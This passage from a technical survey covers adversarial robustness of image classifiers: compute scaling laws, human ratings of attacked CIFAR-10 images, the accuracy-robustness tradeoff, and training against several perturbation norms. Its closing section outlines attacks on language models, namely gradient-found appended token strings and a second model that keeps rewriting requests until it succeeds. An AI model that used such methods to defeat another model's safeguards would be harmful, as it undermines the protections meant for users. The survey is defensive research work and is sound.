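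As computation increases, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate, but only if the images are good. With ten times the computation, the numbers of parameters and images should each increase about threefold. For the worst set of images, according to a simpler analysis of the training curves, most of any extra computation should go to a larger network because more images of that quality added little.

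### Testing the law

Bartoldson and colleagues used the law to choose the size of the WRN-82-8, the smaller network that beat the previous record with the same amount of training computation. According to the law, the best size for that amount was about 79 million parameters, which allowed training on more than three times as many images. Another run matched the old record with 20% less computation. A third used only synthetic images, each once, and reached 71.7%.

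The fit excluded small networks trained on large datasets, such as the WRN-82-8, so this network's success is evidence that the law extrapolates at least a little. But the improvement is under one point, and the images were also slightly better than those used for the old record. According to the fitted constants, the better split adds about 0.4 points and the better images about 0.3.

The law also helps in deciding how large a network to deploy. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and it classifies each image faster.

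### A plateau near 90%

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The table applies the published constants at several budgets, assuming the best split of each. The accuracies are for 40-step PGD and are about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

| Floating-point operations | Best generator available, FID 1.65 | Perfect generator, FID 0 |
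|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^22 | 76% | 81% |
| 10^23 | 78% | 83% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The 73.71% network used a little over 10^21 operations. Ten times as many would add two or three points, and each further tenfold increase would add less. Perfect images would add about five points without more computation, as much as a hundredfold increase in computation would.

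Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance on this task, classifying photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, at about 90%. They estimate that matching it would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 H100 or MI300 data-centre chips. The best way to use that compute would be to train a network of a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images.

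The slow growth is better established than the exact plateau. Every run was far from the floor, so the floor's estimated height depends on the choice of formula. The paper's more complex formula puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to 87%. The paper's simplest method has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. The straight line gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so it has to bend somewhere, and nobody has trained a network with a low enough loss to show where.

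The constants also describe only one family of networks. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer outperformed the 73.71% WideResNet with fewer parameters and images, so a better architecture can shift the scaling curve, though it isn't known whether it also changes the curve's floor.

### Images that fool people too

A plateau below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or some of the attacked images could be impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, each assigned these images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the original versions.

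On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class, and most people made the same mistake as the network. The others no longer showed any clear object.

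These results conflict with the usual justification for the radius of 8/255, which is that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. If an attack turns a horse into something that people call a dog, the answer "dog" still counts as an error. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, adds the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly to the average number that people got right among the images it misclassified. This assumes that people would classify all 7,371 correctly, which nobody checked. If they missed 2% of them, the estimate would fall to 89.0%.

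Part of the human error also has nothing to do with the attack. The raters' accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they misclassified more than a tenth of the originals too. That would account for three or four of the 9.5 points of human error. The network had also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so the set contains many photographs that were already hard, and some of the 727 may have been unclear before they were attacked.

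Only three people rated the images, and all of them worked on the project and knew CIFAR-10 well. They might have been more inclined than outsiders to find an image ambiguous, or better at recognising it. The team published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could check. The attack also targeted the network rather than the raters, so the 90.46% measures how often the correct object remains visible in these particular images. An attack designed to fool people could lower that figure further.

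The close match between 90.46% and the law's plateau is therefore weaker support for either number than it appears. It is much more certain that invalid images exist, because anyone can look at them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) adds some informal evidence from a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, where the audience saw CIFAR-100 images attacked within the standard radius. Given a short list of classes, most people called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain, as the model had.

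Training can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a dog, or like something between the two, after the ten PGD steps of the standard recipe. The image keeps the label "horse" during training, and some researchers blame this kind of label noise for robust overfitting.

Invalid images explain only part of the gap between networks and people. On the 9,273 images left after removing the invalid ones, estimated human accuracy is 96.46%, 17 points above the network's.

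### Computation without new images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs added a million synthetic images and the others added none. For each level of computation they took the best AutoAttack accuracy and fitted

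accuracy = 50.86 × (operations)^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, so a network at 60% would reach about 61.4%, while carbon emissions would grow about ninefold.

This rate is even slower than the one Bartoldson and colleagues found, probably because the extra computation went into larger networks and stronger attacks but never into more than a million synthetic images. In their own data, the runs with synthetic images improved noticeably faster as computation increased. The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered less in those runs, and network size mattered more.

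A large weakness of the study is that it failed to reproduce a published result. Its WRN-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images reached 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%, and its best network scored 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings but could not find the cause. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so undetected details of the training set-up could easily distort the slope. They suggest that the recipe itself may be fragile, which would make results from different papers harder to compare.

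### More photographs on ImageNet

Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet, where the extra images can be real photographs. Wang increased the size of the largest adversarially trained network from about 200 million parameters to a billion, and the training set from about a million images to more than a billion. The resulting vision transformer reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record.

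Two shortcuts kept the computation manageable. Most of the training used single-step attacks on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, and a short final stage used three-step attacks on full-size images. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut the computation to a quarter and lowered accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the long first stage made no difference to robustness.

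Photographs from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption. This used a frozen text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to connect images with text.

The record network had both more parameters and more data, so its result doesn't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that the poor returns on CIFAR-10 come partly from the benchmark. The benchmark's rules favour images from a generator trained on only 50,000 photographs, whereas a billion web photographs contain a great deal of new information.

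### Does scale help without adversarial training?

Large vision models have already been trained on billions of images in the ordinary way. If that alone made them robust, they would not need the extra computation of adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs in six ways: random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, manipulations with added objects, common corruptions, and changes of artistic style. They then measured how often each model misclassified images it had classified correctly before the change.

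This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, but the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times the data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the parameters lowered it by 12.5 points. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than its quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

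Six volunteers stayed above 93% accuracy on the patterned images at every pattern strength, while the best models were about 87% accurate at the highest strength.

These changes are not L-p attacks, because their size has no limit and no algorithm searches for the change that harms a particular model most. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work, so their trends don't measure robustness as RobustBench defines it.

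In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models with two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, and measured the share of clean accuracy that survived. Moving from about a million training images to the larger ImageNet-21k lowered this share from 0.21 to 0.17 for transformers and barely changed it for convolutional networks, from 0.14 to 0.15. Adversarial training raised this share from 0.12 to 0.52.

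The same study also reports an apparent gain without the added compute of adversarial training. A modern training schedule of 600 epochs, with no adversarial examples, raised the share from 0.12 to 0.47. Most of that gain is probably gradient masking, because nearly all the models without adversarial training fall below 0.1 under AutoAttack.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why neither more data nor adversarial training has solved the problem. They study a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class a probability above 0.9. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats, but also any pattern of noise that the network classifies as a cat with that much confidence.

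To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until that probability passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, mainly with the participation ratio. To compute it, they find the variance of the samples along each independent direction, then divide the square of the variances' sum by the sum of their squares. If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10.

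Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10, while the set for an ordinary WRN-28-10 has a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the network accepts vastly more images as cats than a person would. This is why the mismatch is called exponential misalignment.

A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, including photographs of other classes. The average squared distance between two random images is 3,072 / 6 = 512. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the set is about 500 when the set has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. That is still much larger than an adversarial change within the standard L-infinity radius, which has a squared length of at most 3. In real networks, however, the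 measured distance falls towards zero as the set's dimension rises.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks, most of them adversarially trained. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images were further from those sets. But even the most robust network's set had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. Nearly all samples looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that attacks on a very robust network begin to produce pictures of the wrong animal.

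Large-scale training without attacks did not shrink the sets. CLIP's sets filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions at its full image size, while real photographs of a scene filled about 20. A prompt of random letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom". An ordinary ImageNet network had a similar gap, and adversarially trained ImageNet networks again had lower-dimensional sets.

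The method itself produces part of the correlation with robustness. Every sample starts as independent noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure noise and their dimension is close to the maximum. With a robust network, the search must make a larger change, which removes more of the noise. Lower confidence could also explain some of the fall in dimension, because it makes the 0.9 threshold harder to reach. Robust networks typically assign only 60–70% probability to the right class on test images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

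The measurements still show that these networks classify an enormous number of meaningless images with high confidence. They give less support to the paper's claim that high dimension causes the vulnerability, because adversarial training could change both without one causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension directly. Training a network that way and then running AutoAttack on it would be a much stronger test.

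## What does L-p robustness cost, and what does it leave uncovered?

Adversarially trained networks misclassify more unmodified images than ordinary networks do. Papers on robustness usually give a network's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of the same design trained ordinarily, so the size of the loss is easy to miss. Bunzel built *VanillaBench* to measure this loss for all 186 robust models on RobustBench's four tracks.

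### The accuracy gap

For each robust model, Bunzel calculates how far its clean accuracy falls below several references. These include the best classifier on the dataset, the median one, and the best one up to the year of the robust model, all taken from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. Another reference is an ordinary network of the same architecture, which gives the fairest comparison because the best published classifiers often have quite different designs. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

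| Track | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.49% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 73.12% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 66.61% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

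About half of the architecture matches are proxies. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary WRN-70-16, so used a WRN-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. That CIFAR-10 accuracy seems to have been used as a reference for CIFAR-100 as well. The top CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference of exactly 95.34%. An ordinary WRN-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The mean of 17.5 is therefore almost certainly too high. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten.

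The gap to the best classifier has a different weakness. Bunzel also calculated it without the classifiers that used extra training data, but the best accuracy was the same on all four tracks. That calculation probably still included some models pretrained on large outside datasets.

The averages also mix old models with new ones. On the CIFAR-10 L-infinity track, mean clean accuracy rose from 84.56% for models published in 2020 to 91.42% for those from 2024, and on ImageNet it rose from 60.25% to 77.35%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%.

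Extra data accounts for much of this progress. Huang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 84.62% for a WRN-34-10 trained without synthetic images. A WRN-28-10 reaches 91.12% with a million synthetic images, 92.44% with 20 million, and 93.17% when they add diffusion alignment. Bunzel gives 96.0% for an ordinary WRN-28-10, which leaves a gap of under three points.

A strict comparison would give the ordinary network the extra images too, but it has little left to gain from them. It reached only 96.4% accuracy with Carmon and colleagues' extra photographs.

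### Is the loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features that each carry only a little information about the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for positive inputs and −0.03 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with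 or without the attack.

They proved that in this problem any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The attack makes a positive input's weak features look exactly like a negative's. In 95% of cases the positive input's strong feature is +1, so the attacked input looks the same as an unmodified negative whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It can label an attacked input correctly only by mislabeling the identical unmodified one, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, which is 19%.

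More data doesn't remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Consistent with this, Tsipras and colleagues found that on real images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training when there were more. Clean accuracy also declined as the training radius grew.

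Zhang and colleagues motivated the TRADES split into natural and boundary error with a striped example in which the most probable label changes inside the ball. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images aren't like this. They measured the L-infinity distance between images of different classes. The balls around two images can't overlap if this distance is more than twice the radius. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. In SVHN, the smallest distance is 0.094, about three times the radius, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images.

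They also proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r leaves an image within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same.

But this classifier needs to know every possible image of each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The separation of CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because points in thousands of dimensions tend to be far apart even when they come from overlapping distributions. Among 50,000 examples drawn from the toy problem, the closest two from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, compared with an attack radius of 0.06, yet no classifier for that problem can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge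 that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

Their experiments are better evidence that training causes the loss of accuracy. A PGD-trained network classified 99.84% of CIFAR-10's training images correctly but only 83.51% of its test images, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 50 points. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and slightly raised clean accuracy. With plain PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. So at least some of the loss comes from poor generalisation, which better training can reduce.

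### A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) takes a position between these two. It describes a problem in which a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

With 50,000 training examples, their construction has 23 features. Twenty-two of them are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is set arbitrarily for each combination of these. The sign of the last feature reveals the label, but the feature is so small that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier uses the last feature and is always right. A robust one has to rely on the other 22, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and the classifier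 can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%.

Photographs are much more regular than a random table, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10. Some directions in pixel space contain only a tiny share of the variation between images. An ordinary network that sees only those directions still classifies well, but a robust classifier can't use them because the variation is too small. Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably raised certified robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

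A recent theorem supports the view that flexible classifiers needn't lose much accuracy, at least with enough data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the best possible ordinary two-class classifier with the best possible robust one. The robust decision boundary lies within a constant times epsilon of the ordinary boundary if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √epsilon if it has corners. The theorem assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

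The result has little practical bearing on CIFAR-10. Its constant can grow with the number of dimensions. The version for finite data needs at least about (1/epsilon)^(1.5 × d) examples in d dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 8/255 is a number with more than 6,900 digits.

Extra data has narrowed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 so much that most of the early loss can't have been inherent. Some of the remaining gap may be inherent, since a few attacked images within the standard radius look to people like another class, but nobody has shown how much.

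### From one norm to another

A network trained against one kind of perturbation is partly robust to others, to a degree that depends on the norm. The WRN-70-16 trained against L-infinity attacks scores 69.78% against L2 attacks of radius 0.5, which is close to its 70.69% at the L-infinity radius used in training but 15 points below its L2-trained counterpart.

Robustness to L1 attacks is much worse. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12 an attacker could move just 12 of the 3,072 values across their full range. L-infinity training never includes such concentrated changes. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested five L-infinity-trained networks from RobustBench, whose accuracy was 59–67% under L2 attacks but only 5–11% under L1 attacks. Even the WRN-70-16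 trained with 500,000 extra photographs, which had 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, had 8.1% under L1 attacks.

On ImageNet, architecture affects how well L-infinity robustness transfers to other attacks. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 29.8% under L-infinity attacks to 17.7% under L2 attacks of radius 2, while that of a small transformer, XCiT-S, rose from 41.7% to 45.3%. Both had almost no robustness to L1 attacks. Huang and colleagues' larger networks show the same pattern for L2. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 40.01% and their ViT-B/16 reached 53.26%, although the two were only about two points apart under L-infinity attacks.

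### Training against several norms

The natural remedy is to train on all three kinds of attack. Researchers measure the result by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of them.

The methods differ mainly in how they combine the attacks. MAX runs all three on each image and trains on the worst result, which takes nearly three times the computation of ordinary PGD training. MSD, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm and keeps the most harmful one, which takes about twice the computation. SAT picks one norm at random for each batch, so it needs no extra computation.

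Croce and Hein's E-AT also uses one attack per batch but leaves out L2, because a linear classifier that is robust throughout the L1 and L-infinity balls is also robust on every straight line between them. Its boundary is flat, so it can't cut into the space between the balls without touching one. On CIFAR-10, the two balls together with the space between them contain an L2 ball of radius about 0.6, more than the usual 0.5, whereas the two balls alone contain one of radius 0.22. Deep networks aren't linear, but the rule held in Croce and Hein's tests.

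In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) start from the pair of norms that conflict most. For images that the network classifies correctly under one attack, they add a KL penalty that pulls its predictions under the other attack towards the same answer. They also mix in the parts of an ordinary training update that agree with the adversarial one. The table combines results from both papers for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

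| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
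| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

For this small network, RAMP covers all three norms with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. Compared with L-infinity training, it lowers L-infinity accuracy by about two points and clean accuracy by three, and raises accuracy under L1 attacks by 42 points.

Stronger networks lose more L-infinity accuracy. Three epochs of E-AT raised the WRN-70-16's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. RAMP raised the same network's union accuracy to 53.3%. Union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. RAMP reaches 29.1% on ImageNet, and *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100.

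A larger radius also lowers accuracy. When Jiang and Singh tripled the L2 radius to 1.5 and retrained the ResNet-18 with RAMP, its clean accuracy fell to 74.4% and its L2 accuracy to 37.2%. E-AT reached only 25.5% under L2 attacks, which would be expected from the geometry, since L1 and L-infinity training can cover an L2 radius of only 0.6.

### Changes outside any L-p ball

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning are large in every L-p norm. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, or rotating it by a few degrees, can turn a dark pixel at an object's edge into a bright one. An L-p ball large enough to contain the shifted image would also contain images of other classes. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes depends on the application.

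Croce and Hein tested WRN-28-10s against several attacks of this kind. A patch attack changes a small area of the image, and a frame attack changes its border. Other attacks add optimised fog or snow, distort the image elastically, or alter its JPEG-encoded form. Croce and Hein also tested the networks on common corruptions such as noise and blur, which are not optimised against the network.

| Change | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training | E-AT |
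|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Common corruptions | 71.6% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 33.4% |
| Elastic | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 38.7% |
| Worst of all the attacks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |

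L-infinity training helps a lot against elastic bending and snow, but it makes the network worse under fog. An attacker who can choose among all the attacks still fools the network on 98% of images. E-AT does much better on this measure, mainly because L1 training helps against changes concentrated in a few places.

Robustness to common corruptions is different from robustness to attacks. Jiang and Singh tested a network designed for common corruptions, which classified 91.1% of corrupted images correctly but no images correctly under the JPEG attack. L-infinity training, by contrast, added much more robustness to attacks than to corruptions.

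*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) also found that L2 training transfers to new attacks better than L-infinity training, and that combining the two adds little. E-AT's advantage therefore probably comes from including L1. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that L-p training improves robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or orientation, but that training on most semantic attacks reduces L-p robustness. L-p training is therefore a reasonable starting point even when the expected attacks are not L-p attacks.

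### Captions and text

Adversarial training needs little change for a vision-language encoder, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers and places matching pairs close together. As in Wang's billion-parameter network, PGD moves an image away from its caption and the weight update moves it back. The L-infinity ball still limits changes to the image, but it doesn't cover the accompanying text, which an attacker may also be able to change.

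A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. But the model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and PGD can move these vectors within a ball, which avoids a slow search over possible wordings. The ball covers small disturbances to the embeddings, but it doesn't correspond to a set of sentences with the same meaning. Most points in it match no token, so no user could type them. A synonym's vector may lie far outside the ball, and a nearby vector may belong to a word that reverses the meaning.

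Real attacks on language models also change the length and wording of a prompt. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes one attack that appends a string of tokens found using gradients, and another in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request and succeeds 60–80% of the time after about 20 attempts. Neither attack stays inside a ball around the original embeddings. Training on embedding attacks may still make such prompts less effective, but only tests with actual text can show whether it does. As with images, those tests need strong attacks. Talluri cites a new attack objective that raised the success rate against one defended language model from 2% to 50%.
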